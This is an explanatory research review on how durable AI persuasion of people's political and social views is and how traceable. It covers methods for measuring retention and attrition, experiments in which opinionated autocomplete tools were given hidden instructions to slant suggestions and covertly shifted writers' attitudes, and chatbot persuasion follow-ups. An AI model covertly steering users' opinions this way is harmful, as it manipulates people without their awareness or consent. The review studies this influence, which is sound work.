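# How long AI influence on people's views lasts, and whether people can trace it

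## What counts as a lasting change, and what would it take to trace it?

Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have tested whether artificial intelligence (AI) can change the views people express. In some experiments, a chatbot argued for a policy. In others, an autocomplete tool favoured one side of an issue in the words it suggested for an essay. In many of these experiments, people's stated views moved towards the side the AI favoured.

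Many of these experiments end within minutes of the interaction, so they don't show how long the change lasts or whether people can tell that their view has changed and that an AI changed it. A lasting change matters more, to the person and to an election, than one that fades within days. Someone who knows where a view came from can go back and check the argument, which they would otherwise have no particular reason to do.

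### Beliefs, attitudes, preferences and behaviour

Suppose a town plans to ban private cars from its centre. A resident might believe the ban will make the air cleaner. She might strongly favour it, or choose it over a charge for driving into the centre. She might sign a petition. An AI could change one of these four things without changing the others.

The first is a belief, a view about how the world is. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish states of mind like this from those about how the world ought to be, which include preferences. An attitude is how far a person is for or against something. It usually draws on both kinds of state, so an argument can shift it by changing what the person believes or what they care about.

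A preference is what a person would choose among options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a comparison, in which someone prefers X to Y. A person's attitude can therefore easily change without changing their choice. If the resident's support for the ban rises from 60 to 70 out of 100, but she rates the driving charge at 80, she will still pick the charge. Ratings and choices can also diverge because, as Franklin and colleagues note, people judge the same thing differently when they rate it alone than when they weigh it against an alternative.

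Most studies of AI influence measure attitudes on a survey scale, but some use other outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools earlier experiments on the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, lists intentions, compliance with a request, support for a policy and ratings of how persuasive a message was. Some of these are much closer to real behaviour than others. Giving money away costs something, unlike moving a slider on a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured petition signing and donations separately from attitudes, on the grounds that effects on attitudes and actions do not always match.

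Psychologists also disagree about how stable attitudes are. The older view is that an attitude is a lasting disposition, while newer views are that it varies with mood and context. If the newer views are right, a rating someone gives right after a long argument may partly reflect whatever is freshest in their mind. Measuring again well after the conversation helps to distinguish this temporary effect from a lasting change.

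### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a design typical of the field. Each participant first rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to talk either with a persuader, which was an AI or a human, or with an AI about a non-political topic, as a control. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statement again. Months later, the researchers asked participants to rate it once more.

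Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation. Researchers use the first rating to adjust for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise. People may shift a little just because they answered the same question twice or spent fifteen minutes typing to a machine. If the control group also answers twice and has its own fifteen-minute conversation with the machine, the difference between the groups reflects the persuasion.

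That difference, measured straight after the interaction, is the immediate effect. When agreement is measured on a 0–100 scale, researchers usually report the effect in percentage points, which readers can mistake for the share of people who changed sides. An effect of 10 percentage points means that average agreement was 10 points higher in the treated group. That could happen if everyone moved by 10 points, or if a fifth of them moved by 50 and the rest not at all.

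Other studies use a seven-point scale or add up several questions, so their points can't be compared directly. Researchers then divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. If the SD is 25 points, a 10-point effect is 0.4 SD. *Assessing Attrition Bias*, a methods paper from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US programme that reviews education research, gives the example of an effect of 0.25 SD, which would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

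### Retention, and why the control group has to come back

Retention is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) uses the same definition. Here is an invented experiment on the car ban, with average agreement in each group:

| | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the ban | 50 | 62 | 58 |
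| Control conversation | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| Difference between groups | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The immediate effect is 10 points. A month later it is 4 points, so retention is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

The control group's score also rose, perhaps because the local paper ran a series on air pollution that month. If the researchers had surveyed only the treated group again, they would have seen its 12-point rise shrink to 8 and put retention at 67%. If they had compared the treated group's new score with the control group's old one, they would have found a remaining effect of 6 points and put retention at 60%. Both figures would include any effect of the news as part of the chatbot's effect. If the news had turned people against the ban, the same methods would have made the chatbot's effect look shorter-lived than it was.

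Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, express this as a formula in which the change in the gap between two groups equals the treated group's change minus the control group's change. In the table, that is (58 − 62) − (54 − 52), or −6. So a gap can close without anyone going back to an old opinion. If the treated group had stayed at 62 while the control group climbed to 58, retention would again be 40%, but the treated group's average would not have fallen, and the chatbot would only have changed people's views sooner.

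A follow-up can also answer two easily confused questions, whether the groups still differ and whether the difference has shrunk. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) tests the first in its main analysis, which compares each conversation with a neutral one at each point in time, and the second in an appendix, which examines how the differences changed between the two surveys. Finding a clear effect on the day and an unclear one two weeks later is not enough to show that the difference shrank, because the two estimates may be too imprecise to tell apart.

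Retention doesn't measure the size of the lasting effect. Keeping 80% of a 2-point effect leaves 1.6 points, while keeping 40% of a 10-point effect leaves 4. When the immediate effect is small, a little noise in measuring it changes the ratio a lot. The immediate and later effects should also be measured in the same people, so retention depends on who answers the second survey.

### People who don't come back

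Some participants always ignore the follow-up invitation. This can bias the estimate if dropping out is related to the outcome, whereas purely random dropout only shrinks the sample and makes the estimate less precise.

Suppose that a month after the car-ban experiment, half of the treated group are still 8 points more favourable than they would otherwise have been, and the effect on the other half has gone. The true average effect is 4 points. Suppose also that everyone in the first half answers the follow-up, because they have become interested in the topic, but only half of the others do. The average effect among those who answer is 5.3 points, and retention looks like 53%. The treated group has lost a quarter of its members. If the control group has also lost a quarter, at random, the estimate is still too high even though the dropout rates match.

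The What Works Clearinghouse calculated the bias that dropout could cause under a range of assumptions. When 60% of each group respond, the bias ranges from zero to 0.17 SD, depending on how strongly the outcome is related to willingness to respond and how much that relationship differs between the groups. Data from three education trials best fitted assumptions that give a bias of around 0.03 SD. Those trials measured pupils' test scores, though, and adults deciding whether to answer another survey about politics may behave differently. In the car-ban example, the remaining 4 points equal 0.16 SD, with an SD of 25 points, so in the worst case dropout alone could produce an apparent effect of that size. This is a bigger problem for late effects than immediate ones, because late effects tend to be smaller and more people have dropped out by then.

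Researchers have several checks, none of them complete. The simplest is to compare the people who returned with those who didn't. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared the starting ratings and gender of the 47 people who returned and the six who did not, but six people are too few to reveal much. Even in a large study, this check covers only what the researchers knew at the start, so it can miss people who dropped out because of how the conversation affected them.

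A stronger approach is to calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. EGAP's guide *10 Things to Know About Missing Data* notes that the bias can be bounded even though it may be unknowable. The crudest method fills in the most extreme answers for everyone who is missing. If a quarter of each group is missing, the possible effects span 50 points on a 0–100 scale. That range is too wide to be useful for an effect of 4 points, so researchers mostly use milder assumptions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared return rates, gave more weight to the kinds of people who had returned less often, and calculated bounds. They also computed the immediate and later effects from the same re-surveyed conversations, so that a change in who answered could not be mistaken for a change in opinion.

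### When a follow-up finds nothing

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. People often claim that an effect has gone when a result misses this threshold. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, explain the mistake with a medical trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The trial's researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they had only 100. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments worked equally well, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

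Follow-ups of persuasion are prone to the same error. Suppose the 4-point effect in the car-ban study has a 95% confidence interval of −1 to 9, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The result is not significant because the range includes zero, but the range also includes 9, which would be 90% retention. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the effect disappeared or mostly lasted.

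If an effect fades over time, a study needs more people to detect it later. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect of 4 points as reliably as one of 10 takes about six times as many people. Dropout also leaves fewer people to measure at later follow-ups.

To show that an effect has gone for practical purposes, researchers need a different test, called an equivalence test. They choose a margin they would regard as too small to matter, say 2 points either way, and check that the data rule out anything larger. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues require this test before anyone records a difference as zero. Similarly, a finding of no significant decay does not show that the whole effect survived.

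### Three parts of tracing

To trace an influence, a person has to notice the attempt, notice that their view has changed, and name the source of the change. They can do one of these and fail at another.

Daniel's sister talks up electric cars whenever the family meets. He knows she is trying to persuade him and teases her about it. In June he tells a colleague that his next car will be electric and that he has always leaned that way, though a year ago he thought electric cars were a fad. Daniel noticed his sister's attempt but not the change in his own view, so he has no reason to look for a source. Even if he had noticed the change, he might still have credited a magazine review.

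Research on advertising has long made similar divisions. Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, separates awareness of what sets off a mental process, awareness of the process itself and awareness of its outcome, and notes that a person may lack any of them. Noticing the attempt also depends on experience. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with persuasion. That knowledge is easier to apply to a car salesman than to an autocomplete suggestion, which looks like help with phrasing.

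Each part needs its own measurement. Researchers can ask people whether the AI was trying to persuade them. They can also ask people to recall their first rating, then check it against the recorded one. Naming the source is harder to test, partly because it depends on source memory, the memory of where an idea came from, and partly because nobody knows the right answer for any one person. An experiment can estimate the average effect but not what a particular resident would have thought without the chatbot. In the car-ban table, the treated group had risen 8 points from its starting point after a month and the control group had risen 4, so half of the treated group's rise would have happened anyway. A resident who says the newspaper changed her mind may well be right.

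The control group also talked with a chatbot, but not about cars. Researchers can count how many of its members still say the chatbot changed their view of the ban, which gives a baseline for how often people name an AI that had nothing to do with it. They can then check whether people in the treated group name the chatbot more often than that. The result also matters for consent, because it is hard to agree to an influence, or to withdraw agreement, without being able to tell that it happened.

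## Does writing with an opinionated autocomplete change what people think?

Email programs, word processors and phones offer to finish people's sentences as they type. Anyone who controls such a tool can make it favour one side of an issue, which makes it an opinionated writing assistant. The user sees a few grey words after the cursor and presses a key to keep them. She has little reason to suspect that anyone is trying to persuade her, because no one has argued with her and she can delete the words.

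Researchers had already found that slanted writing suggestions could influence people's reviews of films and restaurants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) examined whether such suggestions on a public issue would change writers' own views as well as their text.

### Essays about social media

The 1,506 participants, all in the United States, read a post on a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit that asked whether social media is good for society. They had to reply in at least five sentences. A computer randomly assigned 507 of them to write alone, 508 to use an assistant that favoured social media and 491 to use one that criticised it.

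The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the software requested a continuation and displayed it letter by letter. The writer could press Tab to accept the next word, ask for a different suggestion or keep typing.

The slant came from instructions that the writer never saw. The software put a line before the writer's text asking GPT-3 to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. That line alone wasn't enough, because the suggestions tended to follow the writer's view when she argued firmly for the other side. The researchers therefore added another instruction just before her latest sentence. Outside raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of suggestions that only completed a sentence the writer had started.

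Five hundred other people then labelled the essays sentence by sentence. People who had written alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. People with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical one were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from logistic regression, so they probably mean that the odds doubled, not the number of such sentences. Doubling the odds raises a 28% share to about 44%. Each assistant moved the essays by about 0.5 SDs.

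After writing, everyone answered a survey. In the control group, who wrote alone, 35% said that social media is good for society and 33% said that it isn't. Of those who wrote with the favourable assistant, 45% said that it is good. Compared with the control group, the favourable assistant moved attitudes by 0.22 SD, and the critical one moved them by 0.19 SD in the other direction.

Attitudes therefore moved less than half as much as the essays, and part of the change in the essays probably did not come from a change of mind. Convenience could explain some of it, since participants earned a flat $1.50 and could finish sooner by accepting suggested text. People who took less than 160 seconds wrote more slanted essays than people who took four to six minutes, though the slower writers' essays also leaned clearly towards the assistant's side. Few people let the assistant write the whole essay.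 On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences with no help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

People also approve text that makes them sound more extreme than their own writing does. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek draft political opinion paragraphs for 1,501 British adults, based on each person's own rating, notes or paragraph. They didn't tell the models to take a side. The writers could edit each draft until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the drafts, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. Readers judged the writers to be more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100, when they saw the AI-assisted paragraphs. So even when a writer has approved a slanted text, it is weak evidence that their views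 have changed.

The survey answers are better evidence, but people who have just written that social media harms teenagers may want to sound consistent a minute later, or may guess what the researchers hope to find. To make guessing harder, Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask the main question immediately after the writing task, and only about 14% of participants thought the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. A wish to sound consistent is harder to rule out without asking the same people again on another day.

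### What the writers noticed

Jakesch and colleagues asked the people who had used the assistant whether its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Among people whose own view matched the assistant's, 10% said no. Among people whose view it contradicted, 30% said no and more than half said yes. The raters had found that most of the suggestions took one side, so most people don't seem to have noticed the slant. But the question asked about balance and reasonableness together, so someone who found the suggestions one-sided but reasonable could have answered either way.

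The researchers also asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed people's thinking and argument. About 34% of those who shared its view said yes, as did about 20% of those who didn't. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of the influence, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they failed to notice the slant. The share who called social media good was 10 percentage points higher with the favourable assistant. The tool could have produced that difference by changing the answer of only one person in ten, in which case most people who denied any influence on their opinion were right. The essays changed more than the opinions did, so more people were probably wrong about the assistant's influence on their argument than about its influence on their opinion.

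The division into people who shared the assistant's view and people who didn't is also unreliable. The researchers didn't ask for opinions beforehand, because stating a view can commit a person to it. Instead, they asked people at the end what they had thought before the task. Random assignment should have made the groups' true earlier opinions alike on average, yet the answers differed by 0.14 SD depending on the assistant. Some participants seem to have misremembered their earlier views as closer to their new ones. Someone whose view the assistant had changed could then be counted as having agreed with it all along, and might believe this herself.

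### The same arguments as a list

Four of the five researchers later ran a larger study with two new colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which included two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The two studies therefore don't come from independent teams.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone. A second received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments for testing and then wrote without help. Afterwards, everyone took a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to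 hide its purpose.

On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone.

The autocomplete changed people's views more than reading the arguments in a list did. Since people were assigned to groups at random, the difference probably comes from how the arguments reached them, and not just from learning things they hadn't known. The experiment didn't isolate which part of the delivery mattered. The list appeared once, before people started writing, while the autocomplete made suggestions as they decided what to write, fitted each one to the current sentence, and offered another at the next pause.

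Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the extra effect to people including the AI's viewpoints in their own essays. The researchers don't yet know why this would change attitudes. People may adjust their views to fit what they have written (cognitive dissonance), infer their views from what they have written (self-perception), or have one side's arguments freshest in their minds (biased scanning).

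### An earlier baseline and two warnings

Nobody recorded participants' opinions before they wrote in the 2023 study, so the second experiment had its 1,097 participants rate their attitudes weeks before the writing task. They then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on the newer GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. For example, when one participant typed "In my view", the assistant continued with a sentence arguing that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

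People who had the assistant moved away from their own earlier ratings and towards its position, while people who wrote alone showed no such shift. Writing an essay or answering the question twice is therefore unlikely to have caused the change. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 survey because it compares each person with a rating she gave at the time instead of one she reconstructed afterwards.

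Participants were again poor at recognizing the influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Dolan reports that most also rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

The researchers expected people to resist the influence if they knew about the bias. They warned some participants before the writing task and debriefed others right after it. Neither the warning nor the debriefing measurably reduced the shift in their views.

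How surprising this is depends on what was in the warning. Science News likens it to the standing notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, described a more specific warning in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, saying the team had told people that the AI would be, or had been, biased. Either way, someone told only that a tool may be biased still has to work out which side it favours and how far to correct for it. If they are told after writing, they also have to work out which parts of their essay they would have written anyway.

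The warnings may have modestly reduced the effect without the experiment detecting it, because the 1,097 people were spread over several conditions, with only a few hundred in each. But the experiment makes it unlikely that a brief warning removes most of the effect.

### People who accepted no suggestions

Roughly 30% of the people with the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and their attitudes were also closer to the AI's position than the control group's. In 2023, about one in four had accepted nothing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that just seeing the suggestions may be enough to change someone's view. If so, the influence would be harder to trace, because people who rejected every suggestion would feel especially sure that the tool hadn't influenced them.

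The evidence for it is suggestive, but the comparison isn't randomised. Although a computer assigned the assistant, participants chose whether to accept its suggestions, and people who refuse every suggestion may differ from others in ways that also affect their attitudes.

In an invented example, people writing alone average 3 on the five-point scale. About 30% of them know the subject well and average 3.4, while the rest average about 2.8. A similar group writes with an assistant that favours the upper end of the scale, and the well-informed 30% ignore it. Even if the assistant has no effect on them, they will average 3.4, 0.4 points above the control group. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for the effect of seeing the suggestions.

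Comparing people who accepted no suggestions with the whole control group could also underestimate the effect. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted fewer suggestions when the assistant contradicted their views, so those who accepted none may have started further from the AI's position than the average participant.

Ratings from weeks earlier, which only the second experiment collected, would help researchers measure how much each person's views changed. They still wouldn't settle the question, because people who refuse every suggestion might also change their minds more, or less, than others when they write an essay. A better test would randomly assign some writers to see suggestions they can't accept. Until someone runs that test, the secure result is the average effect on everyone who had the assistant, whether or not they accepted its suggestions.

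### How suggestions take the place of a writer's own ideas

Interviews with writers help show how a suggestion could influence someone who rejects it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about social media with an assistant that either favoured or criticised it. Right afterwards, they played back a recording of each person's session, with every pause and suggestion, and stopped it to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, 462 of them by people who had written without an assistant. That analysis examines the earlier data more closely, so it is not a new test of whether attitudes change.

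In standard theories of writing, a writer reads the question, recalls experiences and arguments, and then puts some of them into words. The interviewees also began by recalling experiences. One remembered making friends during the pandemic, and another thought of his wife, who had lost friends over political arguments online.

When participants paused to look for their next idea, a suggestion appeared within a second or two, giving them a finished sentence to read. Bhat and colleagues call this step attention capture. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," said one participant, who started typing fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing.

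The timings from the larger dataset fit this account. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. The researchers simulated the same tool for the control group, whose members also paused to think, and found that suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds. People with the assistant probably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging the suggestions.

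Most interviewees kept a suggested sentence if they broadly agreed with it, and some kept it if it just didn't contradict their views. Judging a sentence took less effort than writing one. Several people admired the prose so much that they credited the AI with knowledge of the subject, and two of them came to trust it enough to accept suggestions with the tab key without reading to the end.

When a question has many true answers, writers can easily agree with an AI's suggestions and still let them determine which answers they write about. A person can believe both that social media keeps families in touch and that it spreads false news. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits, but he kept accepting critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". He never accepted a sentence he thought was false, but he ended up with an essay about fake news, harassment and mental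 health.

Writers more often reject suggestions that conflict with a settled expectation. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people write short stories, some of them with single-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. Some suggestions followed gender stereotypes, such as a male doctor, and others went against them. Writers rejected the counter-stereotypical suggestions much more often. Those suggestions did affect some stories, but stereotypical stories remained more common in every scenario, even when writers saw only counter-stereotypical suggestions. Single words may have less influence than whole sentences, and the researchers measured the stories people wrote, not their beliefs about men and women.

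After accepting a sentence from the AI, Bhat's interviewees shortened it, swapped in words they would normally use or added an example from their lives, but they usually kept the main idea. One man accepted the AI's general claim that social media connects people and then supported it with his own experience.

People who rejected suggestions often responded to them anyway. Two interviewees disliked the assistant's position and wrote counterarguments, so the suggestions still determined what they wrote about. Someone could be influenced in this way without accepting any suggested words, although arguing against a suggestion might just as easily push their attitude away from it.

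Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics to see how far the AI's ideas spread. In the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. People who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of mentioning it as people who had seen none. When the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

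Those odds somewhat overstate the influence. The model continued whatever the writer had already typed, so someone who began by writing about addiction would also have received suggestions about addiction. The comparison between groups avoids this problem because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch and connecting with the wider world.

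The writers felt in control. They could reject, edit or delete anything, and several took this as proof that the AI hadn't influenced them. One said he couldn't have been influenced because he had turned down some of the suggestions. Another saw in the replay that he had moved away from his neutral starting position, but said he was fine with that because he could always have taken the words back. The writers did have the final say over each sentence, but they couldn't reject a suggestion in favour of an idea they hadn't had, and the replay couldn't show them what they would have thought of with more time before a suggestion appeared.

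This may partly explain why the warnings failed. A warning about bias encourages people to look for sentences that are false or extreme. If much of the influence comes from reasonable sentences that all favor the same side, a careful writer could check each one and still end up with a one-sided essay. Bhat and colleagues didn't measure attitudes in their interviews, so the evidence that writing a one-sided essay changes the writer's view comes from the two earlier studies.

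### No one has yet asked the writers again

Experiments by Jakesch, Williams-Ceci and their colleagues show that an opinionated writing assistant can influence people who mostly don't notice its slant. They don't show how long the influence lasts, because the researchers measured attitudes right after the writing. The second 2026 experiment included a gap of several weeks, but it came before people used the assistant.

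In May 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reported that the researchers had repeated the result on another topic and were looking into how long the effects last. Nearly three years later, Dolan said it was still unclear whether they persist over weeks or months. No delayed follow-up of any autocomplete experiment appears to have come out by December 2026.

Such a study would be feasible, since the 2026 team has already brought people back weeks after a first survey. One more survey a month after the essay would measure how much of the effect lasted. If half of the 2023 effect remained, or about 0.1 SD, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, before allowing for dropout. Adjusting for an earlier rating would reduce that number. Researchers would also have to decide when to debrief participants. Debriefing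 them immediately might alter the effect, but waiting a month would leave them unaware during that time that someone had tried to influence them.

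## How much of a persuasive conversation remains after weeks and months?

Several teams have re-surveyed people ten days to ten months after they talked with a chatbot, but no one has done this with people who wrote with an opinionated autocomplete. In most of these conversations, the AI openly argued for a position and people could argue back. The immediate effect on political attitudes shrank by more than half within a month and was mostly gone within ten months. The reduction in belief in conspiracy theories had not measurably shrunk after two months.

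### Confidence after ten to 21 days

In the study with the shortest of these follow-ups, Sevi and Mekik's *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, a nationally representative sample talked with GPT-4 for three rounds about an issue such as housing, immigration or the economy. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to reinforce the person's view, challenge it or stay neutral. They measured how sure people were of their views straight after the conversation and again 10 to 21 days later.

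The AI lowered people's confidence by about 4 percentage points on average, and the effect persisted at the second survey. The AI raised confidence much less reliably. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports no evidence of strengthening. That paper lists 1,968 participants, while Sevi and Mekik count 1,293 who took part in both surveys. If 1,968 is everyone who started, about a third had dropped out within three weeks.

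Someone can become less sure that the government should cap rents and still want the cap, so a fall in confidence is not necessarily a change of side. The word "persisted" also leaves unclear how much of the effect remained, because a 4-point drop that had shrunk to 2 points would still have persisted.

### Policy attitudes after one month

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which adults in the UK talked about politics with 19 AI models. In the first experiment, they followed up a month later with people who had talked with GPT-4o. These participants had two conversations, one on a policy from a list of ten and another on an issue from a much broader set. Across the three experiments, the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

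The first conversation moved attitudes by 8.8 points out of 100, and 3.2 points (36%) remained a month later. The second moved them by 9.0 points, and 3.8 points (42%) remained. All four effects come from people who answered both surveys. The 95% confidence intervals for the remaining effects were 2.1 to 4.2 points and 2.9 to 4.6 points, so some of the change clearly lasted.

The paper presents this as evidence of durable attitude change, which is fair, although around 60% of the effect had gone in a month.

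The same follow-up included people who had only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. The message moved their attitudes by 6.1 points that day, and 3.0 points (50%) remained a month later. The conversation's effect was almost 3 points larger than the message's at first, but the two were nearly equal after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this directly and found that the conversation's lead had shrunk by 2.8 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2).

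The headline result, that talking with the AI was about 40% more persuasive than reading its message, was measured within minutes of the conversation. A month later, the evidence for any advantage is weak, though the estimate for the message (1.5 to 4.5 points) is too imprecise to show that the two were equally persuasive.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

Much of the case that AI persuasion lasts goes back to Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An AI condensed each answer into a one-sentence statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who rated their statement above 50.

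In the first of two experiments, a computer assigned 60% of these people to talk with GPT-4 Turbo about their theory and the rest to talk with it about a neutral topic. The AI had each person's reasons and rating and was instructed to argue them out of the belief. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Across both experiments, the conversations took about eight minutes.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. The researchers contacted people again after ten days and two months and found no significant change at either point. The estimated change after two months was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of about −2.2 to 2.3.

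If this interval describes the change in the gap between the groups, it rules out a loss of more than about 2.3 points, or 14% of the immediate effect. Costello and colleagues also made the pessimistic assumption that the 14% of participants who hadn't completed the follow-up had returned fully to their original belief. The effect was then 12.7 points, or about three-quarters of the immediate effect.

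The lasting change was mostly a loss of certainty. Right after the conversation, 27% of the treated group had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Nearly three-quarters of the treated group therefore still leaned towards their theory, though less strongly than before.

The paper has since needed a correction, and in 2026 its journal, *Science*, issued an expression of concern, which warns readers of a possible problem. According to a news release by Meagan Phelan for the journal's publisher, the researchers had not applied their screening rules as the paper described, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers found the inconsistencies themselves and say that a reanalysis supports their findings.

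In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released the corrected data. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the original abstract. The revised abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later. The more detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so their corrected values may differ.

The documentation for the corrected data also shows that both follow-ups were part of the first experiment, which had 748 eligible people. The second experiment, which had 1,346, replicated the immediate effect, though it was somewhat smaller. The evidence for durability therefore comes from about a third of the people in the study.

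### Policy attitudes after five to ten months

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study comparing AI and human persuaders. Three of its experiments covered ten UK policies. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers told the AIs to fill their messages with facts and evidence because earlier work had found this strategy the most effective. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

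In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people, about 69% of those in the three experiments, rated the same policies again. This was around ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third.

In the re-surveyed conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) but was still detectable. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) and was no longer detectable.

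Most of the AI's effect had disappeared. The confidence interval for the share that remained runs from roughly 3% to 26%, so even at the upper end about three-quarters of the effect was lost. The average doesn't show whether everyone kept about a seventh of the change or a seventh of the people kept all of it.

The data don't establish that AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion, even though the AI retained 14% of its initial effect and the humans 5%. If the human persuaders had also retained 14%, their effect would have been about 1 point, well inside their confidence interval. The AI would still have led by 0.9 points because its initial effect was larger. The measured lead was 1.5 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 2.4. Since 0.9 falls within that interval, the results are consistent with both effects fading at the same rate.

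The AI's lead over the humans is smaller than its total effect, but it is also the more precise estimate. In the first two experiments, the control group accounted for only 1,547 conversations, compared with 6,489 for the AI at full speed, which makes comparisons with the control group noisier. Similar shares of the AI and human groups returned for the follow-up, and the AI's lead remained after the researchers corrected for people who hadn't come back. These checks support the lead more directly than the 1.9 points, which depend on the control group. The researchers registered the original experiments in advance, but not the follow-up.

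Still, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue about their own results, a difference that lasts for months is evidence that some views did change on the day. Participants who moved a slider to please the researchers, or who clicked without thinking, would have little reason to give a matching answer most of a year later. This argument applies only to the part of the difference that lasted, and the 11 points that vanished could partly reflect such answers.

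In a fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 bonus and the same choice, and neither effect was still detectable. The AI's lead over the fundraisers had fallen from 15 pence to 1.4 pence, with an interval of −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of it remained.

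This second gift was a new decision, which makes it a stricter test than rating the same policy again. Someone could still believe the charity does good work but feel they had already given enough. If so, the AI's success in the first round might have reduced its apparent effect in the second.

### How quickly the effect fades

The table gives the follow-ups with enough detail to compare. Effects are in points on a 0–100 scale.

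| Delay | What people did | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Talked with GPT-4o about one of ten policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 1 month | Talked with GPT-4o about a broader set of issues (same study) | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| 1 month | Read a message by GPT-4o (same study) | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 2 months | Talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | 16.8 | No measurable change | Close to 100% |
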